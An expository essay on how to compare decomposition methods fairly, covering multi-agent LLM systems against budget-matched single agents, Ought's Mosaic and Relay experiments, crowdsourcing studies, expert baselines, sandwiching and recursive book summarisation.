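These models didn't think at length before answering. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with three small models that do. It compared three ways of spending the same number of thinking tokens: one long attempt, several attempts with a vote, and several attempts that a further call merged into one answer. With a nominal 24,000 thinking tokens on 30 competition problems, the best of the three models solved 20 in one attempt, 19 with a vote of three, and 24 when it merged three attempts. A small DeepSeek model solved 12, 11 and 12, respectively.

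Voting isn't always the best way to use a budget for repeated attempts. A call that reads all the attempts can do better. It resembles the combining step at the top of a tree, except that each attempt answers the whole question instead of a part of it. But different outcomes on a few problems would change these results. The budgets were also only minimums, because the experimenters made a model keep thinking until it reached the target but didn't stop it from going over.

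Larger collections of results mostly support the 2024 finding. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 comparisons in which the system beat a single answer from one model and a result for repeated sampling was also available. The advantage disappeared against repeated sampling in 53 of them and survived in the other 70, so sampling explains a large part of the reported gains but not all of them. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that automatically designed systems consistently did worse than chain-of-thought with voting while costing up to ten times as much. On one dataset, systems designed by experts beat the automatic ones on both accuracy and cost, which suggests that the problem was partly the designs and not the use of several agents as such.

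Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system is probably the best-known evidence on the other side. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) reports that a lead agent with subagents did 90.2 percent better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal research benchmark, using roughly 15 times as many tokens. But Anthropic's 15-fold figure was relative to ordinary chat, and a single agent used about four times as many tokens as chat. On those figures, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent would. Without a single-agent baseline that uses as many tokens as the team, we can't tell how much of the 90.2 percent came from dividing the work and how much from doing more of it.

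### Tuning both sides and deciding beforehand

A comparison at equal budgets is still unfair if one method has been tuned far more than the other. Someone who has spent three months on a decomposition tree will have rewritten its instructions many times, tried several ways of splitting questions, and fixed the failures she noticed. If she then writes the baseline's prompt in ten minutes, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort. She should spend similar amounts of time and numbers of trial runs on both methods, and tune both on questions she won't use in the test. Giving both the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because instructions that suit a team may not suit a single agent.

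She should also choose the comparison rule and the tree before seeing results. In the invented example, an experimenter could make any of the three methods win by running all three rules and publishing only one. If she tries five trees and reports the best, some of its lead is probably luck, even if every budget matches.

Santos ran a small pilot that is a good example of the procedure. The task was to determine which value-added tax (VAT) applies to a cross-border sale. This takes five decisions: the type of goods or services, which country's rules apply, the rate, whether there is an exemption, and whether the seller or the buyer accounts for the tax. Santos divided these decisions among one, two, three or five workers, all using the same model, tools and checks, and compared these setups with a single agent. The pilot used 40 cases, each run five times, and a rule-based program supplied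 the correct answers.

Before looking at any results, Santos chose the two-worker arrangement for comparison with the single agent at equal token use. That arrangement averaged 14,590 tokens per case. Santos then gave the single agent a longer role description, worked examples and room for notes, aiming to bring its use within 10 percent of that figure on eight separate development cases. Santos ran the single agent on the 40 test cases without further adjustment and reported that it used an average of 13,230 tokens per case, 9.3 percent less than the target.

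The single agent was right 76.5 percent of the time and the two workers 83.0 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 16.5 points in the workers' favour to 2.5 points in the single agent's. Santos had decided in advance to report an interval that included zero as consistent with the explanation that a bigger prompt budget, not the number of agents, accounts for any advantage. The result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Santos estimates that it would take about 90 cases to settle whether there is an effect of the size that seemed worth confirming.

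Santos also compared the single agent with whichever arrangement had scored best, which could be chosen only after the results were in. Two and three workers had tied at 83.0 percent, and Santos chose three because they were cheaper. The single agent scored 76.0 percent this time. It used the same tuned prompt as before, so this was in effect a repeat of its earlier measurement. Santos labelled the comparison a check on the main result, not a separate test.

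The pilot also shows how easily tuning can go wrong. At first the software skipped the tuning step and silently ran the single agent with its original prompt. Santos noticed, ran both comparisons again, and changed the program so that it would stop instead of continuing with the wrong prompt. Had Santos missed this, the study would have reported an untuned baseline as tuned.

Santos's comparison has some limits. It matched average budgets, but the single agent still used slightly less, so even a clear win for the two workers would not quite have met the rule in *PACE*. The extra tokens hardly helped the single agent, which had already scored 75.5 percent with its ordinary prompt. They were also too few for a vote among several attempts, because the two workers' budget covers only about 1.2 ordinary attempts. All the cases were synthetic, and all the methods ran on one fairly cheap model.

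In a test of how the systems recover from failures, Santos forced the one-worker arrangement to time out and start again. Its accuracy rose from 72.0 to 88.0 percent, the highest score in the study, at about 2.9 times the usual cost. This was apparently because it made extra complete attempts and the checks filtered them. Santos hadn't planned this as a test of repeated attempts, but the result suggests that a baseline with a larger budget and a good checker would be hard to beat.

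### A large study with a loose match

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied when using several agents helps. They ran 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five architectures and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with standardised tools, prompts and compute. The architectures were a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without voting. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and combines the results, much as the root of a tree does. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents talk to one another.

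The results varied widely by task. On questions about company finances, where different agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time, the centralised team raised accuracy from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. On PlanCraft, where an agent crafts objects in the game Minecraft, every team did worse than a single agent. The independent team fell from 56.8 to 17.0 percent, a relative loss of 70.0 percent. Crafting a wall takes one agent three steps (find the recipe, place the stone, craft). A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

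Kim and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts performance. Its best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent gets more than about 45 percent of tasks right. The evidence for this particular number is weak, although the idea is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve while the overhead of coordination remains. The threshold is the point where the model's small estimated benefit from adding agents equals a penalty that grows with the single agent's accuracy. The estimate of the benefit is so uncertain that it could be negative, and the penalty is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark.

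The full model explained about 37 percent of the variation in held-out results (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, which used only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the coordination measurements added very little. The full model did pick the best architecture for 87 percent of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer language models, it picked the hybrid team each time, even though another team always did better.

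The paper reports that single agents and teams had the same maximum number of iterations in total, and that all systems used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Its other figures fit badly with this. Under the listed settings, a single agent could take 10 iterations, while a centralised team could take 45 (three agents, five rounds, three iterations each), not counting the orchestrator. In practice, the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralised team 27.7. The two succeeded about equally often overall, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Total work was evidently unequal, even if reasoning tokens matched.

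This affects the two headline results differently. The teams lost on PlanCraft even though teams generally did more work, so matching the budgets more closely probably wouldn't change that result. The gain on finance is less certain, because some of it may come from extra work. The turn counts are averages over all the benchmarks, so they don't show how much extra work the teams did on finance. The study also didn't test the obvious alternative of asking a single agent the finance questions several times and taking a vote, since the independent team only joined its answers together.

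### A stricter ledger for agents that serve users

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the 45 percent rule with much tighter accounting. The task was to help a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company while following written policies. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three: an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and a policy adviser.

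The three members of the team shared one token budget per conversation. It counted only completion tokens, meaning everything the models wrote, including hidden reasoning. Yang and Shi left out input because in a pilot the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so if the budget had covered total tokens, the team would have used most of it rereading its instructions. To set the team's limit, they ran the single agent without a limit, found the amount that three quarters of its conversations stayed under, and multiplied it by four. For GPT-5 mini on airline tasks, the team's limit was 109,908 tokens, while the single agent used 20,808 on average.

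The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Over the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the weighted average loss was 28 points, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 44. The team typically used about three to six times as many tokens as the single agent, so by the rule in *PACE* these results exclude a gain for this team at these budgets. About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Yang and Shi therefore removed the token limit for three combinations where the single agent was weak. The team still at best matched the single agent, in one case with 5.5 times the single agent's usual tokens.

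The rule predicts that a team will help when the single agent scores below 45 percent. In two combinations the single agent was clearly below that threshold, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Two cases are too few to reject the rule in general, and conversations may be especially hard to divide because the customer reveals the task bit by bit, so nobody can plan the split in advance. The result also depended somewhat on which model simulated the customer. With a different one, the team beat the single agent by 10 points in the combination where they had tied.

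Yang and Shi also point out a problem with testing such a rule. If a single agent gets lucky in an experiment, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down by the same amount, so plotting the gain against that score will produce a downward slope even if capability has no effect. To avoid this, they measured each model's capability by its scores in the other two businesses. The resulting slope was too uncertain to show whether teams help less as models improve.

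The researchers tried to separate the harm done by dividing the work from any harm done by elaborate planning, so they gave a single agent the team's plan-and-review routine and the same token limit. Planning by itself did no detectable harm. On phone-company tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary single agent and 12 percent for the team. It also beat the team on phone-company tasks with GPT-5 nano, and tied with it on airline tasks.

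However, the agent working alone had the tool definitions, and the team's orchestrator did not. Only 25 percent of the orchestrator's instructions to change the database went through exactly as written, below the 90 percent that Yang and Shi's plan required. Many named tools that didn't exist or used the wrong fields. Giving the orchestrator the definitions raised the figure to 13 out of 18 in a brief trial, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the main experiment with this change. Some of the 28-point loss may therefore come from the missing definitions, and a better-tuned team might lose by less.

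## Comparing a tree with an unassisted worker

An unassisted worker answers the whole question alone, but experimenters can give her either of two budgets. In a node-limit comparison, she gets only the time allowed for one stint in the tree, such as 90 seconds. In a whole-budget comparison, she gets as much time as all the tree's workers combined. People describe both as comparing a tree with "a person working alone", though they measure different things.

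The 13-node tree from the earlier example uses 17 stints of 90 seconds, or 25.5 minutes in total. Suppose it gets 70 percent of a set of questions right, while a person with 90 seconds gets 40 percent and a person with 25.5 minutes gets 85 percent. The tree scores 30 points higher than one of its own workers, so combining their work improves accuracy. It scores 15 points lower than one person who had the same total time and could remember everything she read. In this invented example, whether the tree outperforms an unassisted person depends on how much time that person gets.

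The node-limit comparison tests whether a tree can do more than a single worker, which is all that iterated amplification requires of it. This is an easy test to pass, because the tree uses 17 times as much work. Comparing the tree with a vote among 17 people with 90 seconds each would better test whether dividing the question helped. If a tree can't beat one of its own workers, the extra work has been useless or harmful.

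The whole-budget comparison measures how much isolation hurts performance. If the tree does worse, its workers' inability to see what the others know has outweighed any benefit of dividing the question, at least at that budget. The tree might also reach 85 percent if given 50 minutes, so the 15-point loss doesn't show that it has a low ceiling. Nor does the loss refute the factored cognition hypothesis, which allows any amount of waste. The 30-point gain isn't evidence of efficiency, and treating it as such could lead someone to use a tree when one person given the whole budget would have produced a better answer.

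Each baseline also has practical problems. If the question comes with a passage that nobody can read in 90 seconds, the node-limit worker is close to guessing and almost any tree will beat her. The baseline in Ought's 2020 study, where people judged claims without any evidence, is weaker still. The whole-budget baseline gets harder to run as trees grow. In Ought's thought experiment, two steps of amplification take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, during which a lone person would learn a lot of physics. Three steps would take about 250,000 hours, or 125 working years, which is longer than anyone could work.

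### One person doing all the pieces

In mid-2018, Ought planned to compare isolated workers with a single person who writes the sub-questions, answers them and combines the answers herself, remembering everything as she goes. Ought had so far run only informal single-user experiments, and it wanted an easy way to gauge how much harder true isolation makes the task. It planned to use about five participants and a human manager who would pass the work around.

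This baseline is useful because it separates two causes of overhead. Let W be the total work needed for an answer of a given quality:

W(tree) / W(alone) = [W(self-split) / W(alone)] × [W(tree) / W(self-split)]

The left side is the overhead ratio. The first factor on the right is the increase in work from splitting the question into explicit pieces, and the second is the further increase from giving those pieces to people who can't see the rest. If a question takes someone 10 minutes alone, 20 minutes when she splits it herself and 60 minutes in a tree of separate workers, the factors are 2 and 3, and the overhead ratio is 6.

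Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, measured the first factor for very simple tasks. They recruited 110 people online and gave each person one kind of task to do both whole and in pieces. Some added up ten prices, either from a whole receipt or by seeing one price at a time and adding it to a running total. Others sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, either by dragging the lines into order or by comparing two at a time. The rest transcribed 30 seconds of an audiobook, in either one clip or five.

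Working in pieces took longer overall but produced fewer errors. Adding up the whole receipt took about 55 seconds. Splitting the task added about 42 seconds according to the paper's text, but about 19 according to its statistical model, so the split version took either 1.8 or 1.3 times as long. According to the model, the share of wrong totals fell from about 10 percent to 5 percent. The estimate for receipts alone is very uncertain, but the improvement across all three tasks was statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues suggest that writing down the intermediate steps reduced how much people had to remember. About 77 percent of participants preferred working in pieces.

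Transcribing a clip in pieces didn't take significantly longer, probably because people who had the whole clip were already splitting it. They stopped and started it several times as they typed. How much time splitting adds therefore depends on how far the imposed split differs from how a person would split the task anyway.

These results are encouraging for trees, but the experiments did not test the hardest parts of decomposition. The experimenters had already worked out how to divide each task, and the same person did every piece, so no one had to hand work to a stranger. An equal-cost baseline would also have let people spend the extra 19 to 42 seconds checking their sums, which might have removed some of the errors without splitting the task.

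### Reading comprehension in Mosaic

The seven Mosaic sessions tested both factors at once. Ought ran them over about two months in late 2018. Each lasted an hour and had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety group) and similar organisations, for a total of about 50 hours of participants' time. In all but one session, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, generally with 90 seconds per workspace.

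According to Ought, questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours by decomposition. The sessions lasted an hour, so participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

From these ranges, the overhead ratio (tree time divided by solo time) is between 60 / 10 = 6 and 120 / 5 = 24. If the questions that took 5 minutes alone took an hour in the tree, and the 10-minute questions took two hours, the ratio would be 12 for both. All these figures are lower bounds, because Ought said "at least" and most of the trees never finished. At 90 seconds per stint, one to two hours is 40 to 80 stints for a question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes.

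The one to two hours could be total work or elapsed time, but total work fits the other numbers better. In the second session, the participants worked on five questions in an hour. With 7 to 10 people, that is at most 1.4 to 2 hours of work per question. If Ought meant elapsed time and the whole group worked on a single question, the ratio would be between 42 and 240.

The solo times seem to be rough estimates, not measurements from a timed trial with the same people. Ought called the sessions exploratory, and they weren't meant to measure efficiency. Participants were still learning how to split questions while the software was changing, so a practised team might have been much faster. But SAT questions have short passages and definite answers, and Ought suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached "the hard core of factored cognition". It tentatively concluded that the approach seemed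 neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

Some of the overhead may have come from the clock. Suppose every new worker needs r seconds to read a workspace before she can do anything useful, and her limit is L seconds. Then the work grows by a factor of:

L / (L − r)

If reading takes 45 of the 90 seconds, the factor is 2. If it takes 75 seconds, the factor is 6, and if it takes all 90, the tree makes no progress no matter how many people join. The formula is too simple for a real tree, but it explains why a short time limit can make a task look harder to split than it is.

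Ought's alternative to a short time limit is to limit what the worker reads to 400 characters, or about 70 words, which most people can read in under half a minute. The worker can then think for as long as she needs, but the limit still prevents her from seeing the whole problem. By the time of Ought's report, only one of its seven sessions had run without time constraints, so there was little evidence of how much removing them helped.

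Limiting text instead of time also changes the node-limit comparison. Under a time limit, the lone worker gets the whole passage for 90 seconds, while under a text limit she gets unlimited time but only 70 words of the passage. An experimenter who switches from one limit to the other has to run the baseline again, because the tree's lead over its own workers could change even if the tree's answers stay the same.

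### Programming in ten-minute turns

Relay, Ought's other experiment of autumn 2018, removed the tree structure. Its puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Players worked on a puzzle one after another, for at most ten minutes each, until somebody got the right answer, which the website could check. Unlike a worker in a tree, each player could read the whole puzzle and everything earlier players had written. Relay therefore tested the effect of limiting how long each person can think about a problem, but not the effect of limiting how much of it each person can see.

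People at Ought published two accounts, which agree that players solved four of the 40 puzzles but differ slightly on other figures. The report from around the end of 2018 gives 98 sign-ups and about 47 hours of work, while the one from July 2020 gives 103 volunteers and 48 hours. The earlier account lists 25 puzzles with at least five attempts, and the later one lists 25 with chains of more than five people. The 281 attempts in the earlier account, at ten minutes each, come to 46.8 hours, which is consistent with its total of about 47.

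The project's leaders were right to decline a direct comparison between Relay and solo work. The later account estimates that one of the players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Relay's nearly 12 hours of work per solved puzzle is 8 to 35 times that estimate, but the ratio is not a reliable measure of overhead.

Most of the puzzles went unsolved, so nobody knows how long they would have taken. The average puzzle received only about seven turns, or 70 minutes of work, and some chains may have ended only because there were too few volunteers for the number of puzzles. Attributing all of that time to the four solved puzzles assumes that the work on every unfinished chain was entirely wasted. The players were also new to the format. Ought found that people needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave the work in better shape for the next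 player, instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves.

The players' uneven skill is a bigger problem, because the 20 to 90 minute figure is for a lone player who succeeds and leaves out the hours of those who would have given up. To settle this, Ought could have randomly assigned players to work alone or in relay, given each lone player as much total time as a chain, and counted the failures in both groups. Without that comparison, the later account concludes only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

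Individual chains are more informative than the averages, and two of them clearly show that their players could build on a stranger's work. On one puzzle, Prize Strings, players reached the answer in three turns, or at most 30 minutes of work, which is near the bottom of the range for a lone player. On another, the final answer was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the program wrongly marked the first digit of each number as unused. The mistake was still there at the end and probably contributed to their failure. By then the program was complicated, and each player had only ten minutes to understand it and find the fault. A lone programmer makes mistakes like this too, but she knows which parts she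 wrote carefully. Players who joined late did not know this, so they had to either trust all of the code or check all of it.

One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step. On a few occasions, reading the puzzle and the notes took the entire ten minutes, in which case the formula above gives no progress. The same player did best when an earlier one had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. Ought similarly advised players to spend part of each turn tidying up for the next person, writing tests for the pieces, and keeping a list of tasks that were ready to start. This takes time that a lone programmer might not need to spend, so a better relay would still have some overhead.

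### Crowds and lone workers

Crowdsourcing researchers have run the kind of solo arm that Relay lacked. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza randomly assigned 28 developers to work alone or in a crowd of seven. Everyone had a four-hour session to write parts of the same online-shopping program. The 14 lone developers used their usual tools, while members of the two crowds received small tasks at random. In a typical task, a developer read a function's description, found one missing behavior, wrote a test for it and added the code, all within 15 minutes. Other members then reviewed the change.

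A crowd produced 5.76 times as much as a lone developer, with seven times as many people. That implies an overhead ratio of about 1.2, and Aghayi and LaToza report that output per developer hour fell by a factor of 1.3. Four reviewers who didn't know how the code had been written found no significant difference in quality.

This is far below the ratio in Mosaic, although the limit on each piece was similar to Relay's. One likely reason is that the crowd didn't have to work out how to divide the program. Somebody had already specified nine functions, and the study didn't count the effort of designing them. The tests and reviews may also have caught mistakes like the one that persisted through 41 players in Relay. But the tasks, people and software were all different, so we can't tell from the gap between 1.3 and 12 how much each of these mattered.

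The experiment wasn't quite a whole-budget comparison either. A crowd had 28 hours and a lone developer had four, so the ratio assumes that a lone developer would do seven times as much in 28 hours. She would probably do more, because she spent some of her four hours setting up. Lone developers took 52 minutes on average to write their first line of code. If they had to set up only once, 28 hours would give them about 8.7 times as much productive time as four hours, and the crowd's overhead ratio would rise to about 1.5, though fatigue would lower it again.

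Another of the study's results compares a piece of work with a whole. Developers in the crowds finished their first task after 44 minutes and those working alone after 164, which the paper describes as a 3.7-fold reduction in the time needed to join a project. But the crowds' first task averaged seven lines of code and the lone developers' averaged 51, so the crowds were slower per line.

*Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020), a short summary of what appears to be the same experiment, reported that working in small tasks *increased* individual productivity and code quality. The full paper is the better source, but the result changed direction between the two accounts, so relying on the exact value of 1.3 would be unwise. The experiment had only two crowds, so one unusually good or bad group could have changed that value a lot.

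Researchers can also compare a crowd with a lone worker by spending about the same amount on each. In a 2011 experiment, researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to write articles about New York City. One worker wrote an outline, others each found a fact for one of its sections, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. An article took 36 jobs on average and cost $3.26. The researchers also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone.

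Raters gave the five group articles an average of 4.01 out of 5 and the individual articles 3.75, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The group articles were also longer, at 658 words compared with 393. Splitting the work therefore gave better results at nearly equal cost, which is the opposite of what Mosaic and Relay suggest. However, the researchers compared only payments and not hours worked, and someone who receives $3.05 for an article can stop as soon as it looks acceptable. The groups may have done better because 36 small jobs got more effort out of people than one large job did.

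The same research found a similar result in a second task, in which workers produced a chart comparing family cars through 54 small jobs, for $3.70 in total. The researchers couldn't get anyone to make a similar chart alone, even when they offered more than the whole group had earned. Splitting therefore has an advantage when workers are strangers with little reason to care. But Ought's definition of the problem assumes that workers are well motivated, and an AI model doesn't need a series of small payments to finish a chart, so the advantage may not apply to the trees that matter for AI safety.

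A tree can also take many more hours than an unassisted worker for about the same money. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation*, discuss Cascade, a method in which crowd workers sort items such as travel tips into a hierarchy of categories, with each worker seeing only a few items or categories at a time. Cascade's results were nearly as good as those of experts working alone and cost about the same, but took about six times as much labour. Because the experts were more skilled than the crowd, the sixfold difference reflects both the extra labour from splitting the task and the gap in skill.

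Cascade also does a lot of avoidable work. It asks five people whether each category fits each item, and in its final check a category needs four votes out of five. Cascade still asks all five even when two have already said no and the rest can't change the result. Bragg and colleagues stopped asking once the answer was settled. They also used a statistical model to choose the questions that would reduce uncertainty the most, since one answer can help predict another. For example, a tip that belongs under "flights" probably also belongs under "air travel". In live tests, their best version needed less than a tenth of Cascade's labour for this step, with little or no loss of accuracy.

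In one worked example of Cascade, this step accounted for 1,580 of the 1,760 small jobs in a round. Cutting those 1,580 jobs to a tenth would leave 338 jobs in the round. If the jobs take about equally long, the overhead ratio would fall from six to about 1.2, although the workers would still see only fragments. The ratio of 6 to 24 in Mosaic came from a few weeks of practice with software that its users were still helping to design, so it may include similar waste.

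## Comparing a tree with an expert on the same budget

An expert baseline is a skilled person who sees all the material and works within a stated budget, which is what a buyer of answers would otherwise pay for. Someone who needs a contract checked can hire a lawyer, so even if a $500 tree of non-lawyers does better than its own workers, it is useful to that buyer only if it also does better than $500 worth of a lawyer's time.

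### Answer key or competitor

An expert in an experiment can either supply the correct answers, as the experts did in Ought's 2020 study, or compete with the tree. The same expert can't do both, because if her answers define what is correct, she automatically scores 100 percent and the tree can at best tie with her.

When the expert's answers are the key, the tree also loses marks on questions that it gets right and she gets wrong. Suppose she and the tree each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly but make their mistakes on different questions. They disagree on 20, so the tree scores only 80 percent. Having her answer everything twice, once within the budget and once with no limit, doesn't help much, because she will remember her first answers and probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

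The solution is to have several experts with plenty of time agree on the key, while a different expert competes within the tree's budget. On questions of judgment, even a careful key has limits. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree 77 percent of the time with the key to TASTE, a set of 92 comparisons between AI safety research proposals that other researchers had judged. A tree that also scored 77 percent would match a typical researcher, even though it fell 23 points short of a perfect score.

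### Equal hours or equal money

Suppose a tree uses 10 novice hours on each question, at $20 an hour. The same $200 buys two hours from an expert who charges $100 an hour. In this invented example, the expert gets 60 percent of the questions right with two hours per question, 70 percent with four and 85 percent with ten.

| | Tree of novices | Expert, equal money | Expert, equal hours |
|---|---|---|---|
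| Hours per question | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Cost per question | $200 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Correct answers | 70% | 60% | 85% |

The tree wins by 10 points at equal money and loses by 15 at equal hours.

The expert needs four hours to match the tree, which cost $400. She would have to charge less than $50 an hour to be the cheaper option. In general, if the tree takes H novice hours and an expert takes h hours to reach the same accuracy, the tree is cheaper when:

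expert's hourly pay / novice's hourly pay > H / h

Here the pay ratio is 5 and the hours ratio is 2.5. The crowdsourcing method Cascade was close to the break-even point, since it took six times the experts' labour and cost about the same.

For a buyer, the right comparison is between a tree and an expert that cost the same amount of money. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers money the more natural unit when people and AI agents are plotted on the same axis. Since pay varies, the experimenter should record the expert's accuracy after two, four and ten hours, so that readers can calculate the cost at their own wage rates.

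### What the expert may use

The expert should have the full text, because without it she differs from the other workers only in being better educated. The time she spends reading it should count against her budget. If she has already read it for another purpose, those hours are left out of the comparison, which is fair only if the buyer could also find someone who already knows the material.

The expert should also have search if the tree's workers have it. Whether to allow her an AI assistant is harder to decide. An expert for hire in 2026 can use a language model, and a buyer has no reason to forbid it. But if she does very well, the experimenter won't know whether her skill or the model was responsible. The clearest design gives the same money to an expert alone, a model alone and an expert with the model. METR points out that the expert with the model should beat either alone if she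 chooses sensibly when to use it, but some studies have found that people do worse with AI help than without it.

Everyone should know their budget before they start. A person who expects to work for a week plans differently from one who has a day, so her notes after the first day may understate what she could have done with a one-day limit.

### Testing where experts exist

The main objection to this baseline is that oversight matters most on tasks where no expert is available or affordable. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks for which scalable oversight is necessary. This makes it hard to verify that any oversight method works on them. If nobody can do a task, there is no expert to compare the tree with and nobody who can write the answer key.

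The usual reply is that researchers should therefore test methods where experts exist, because they can catch failures there. This is convincing for negative results. If a tree misleads non-experts about medicine, where doctors can spot the errors, we have little reason to trust it on questions that nobody can check. Positive results are only indirect evidence about such questions.

Ajeya Cotra turned this reply into an experimental design called sandwiching in a 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything they have written. The experts then score the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a language model to give only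 sound medical advice, and doctors would judge whether they had succeeded. Because the experts serve only as judges, the design doesn't test whether the non-experts' method is worth its cost.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first such experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant and then chose an answer. This method isn't a tree, but a tree could take the assistant's place. One set of questions came from MMLU, whose exam questions often require specialist knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes.

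| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Vote among four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, which is what an oversight method has to achieve. They didn't reach the expert level, but this comparison isn't at equal cost. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the one for QuALITY is for a team of readers with no time limit.

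The QuALITY experts also have no special skill, since any fluent, college-educated reader qualifies, but they have more time. At the study's minimum pay of $20 an hour, a vote among four people with five minutes each costs $6.67, and paying one person to read the story costs $5 to $10. So one properly informed reader costs about as much as the vote. She would be even better value if there were several questions about the same story, because she would only have to read it once.

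Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group of five who did far better unaided than the other four. One scored 84 percent on MMLU and the other 89 percent on QuALITY, both higher than the four-person votes with the model. Excluding them was reasonable for sandwiching, which requires participants who lack something the model can provide. But a buyer would want to hire them, especially since the QuALITY participant had only a quarter of the vote's total time. Some of their lead may be luck, because they were singled out only after the results were in, and the 3-point lead over the vote on QuALITY is small for 100-question tests.

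The non-experts can be models instead of people. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) includes weak-to-strong generalisation among the methods that researchers have tested with sandwiching. In this method, researchers train a larger model on a small model's imperfect labels.

### Saving the evaluator's reading time

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used a tree because the expert baseline took so much human time. A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. People trained the model by writing or comparing summaries at individual nodes. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. The project's human time was enough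 for 100,000 small tasks or at most 2,000 whole-book summaries.

The 50-fold saving is for each piece of training data, not for each book. People took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage at the bottom of the tree and 4 minutes to summarise it. A book that takes 12 hours to read at that speed has about 290 passages. People would need around 31 hours to read and summarise them all, before anyone combined the results, which is more than twice the 13 hours that one reader needs for the whole book. The tree saved time because a model handled almost all the nodes and people worked on only a sample of them.

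For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one. Each reader wrote a summary, then rated the model's summaries and the other reader's. This is a neat way to have the same people write and judge summaries, because no one rates their own.

The human summaries were much better on average than the model's. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 a little over 5 percent of the time and 5 out of 7 a little over 15 percent of the time. Ratings for whole books were also well below the ratings for individual nodes. One reason is that people judged each node only against the text it had received. If a summary lower down was wrong, a faithful summary of it still looked good, because someone who saw only the lower summary could not notice the error. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for instance, the model read a request for a character's hand as a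 marriage proposal, when the rest of the chapter made clear that it was for a dance.

So the saving in reading time came with a weaker check. It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to splitting the book, because the 2021 models could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time. The study also didn't include an expert on the same budget, such as a person who skims the book for an hour or two. That person might write a worse summary than someone who reads all of it, but is the right comparison for a tree with a small budget.

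### Where people overtake machines

A comparison at one budget may not show who does better at another. RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks, compared human experts with AI agents at several budgets. The agents did better at low budgets, but the experts did better at high ones.

In a separate post about this pattern, METR (2026) calls the crossover budget the agent's "expenditure horizon". It is the amount of money at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement, and above which the person is the better buy. According to METR, this happens because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those quickly and then run out, so doubling their budget doesn't double the gain.

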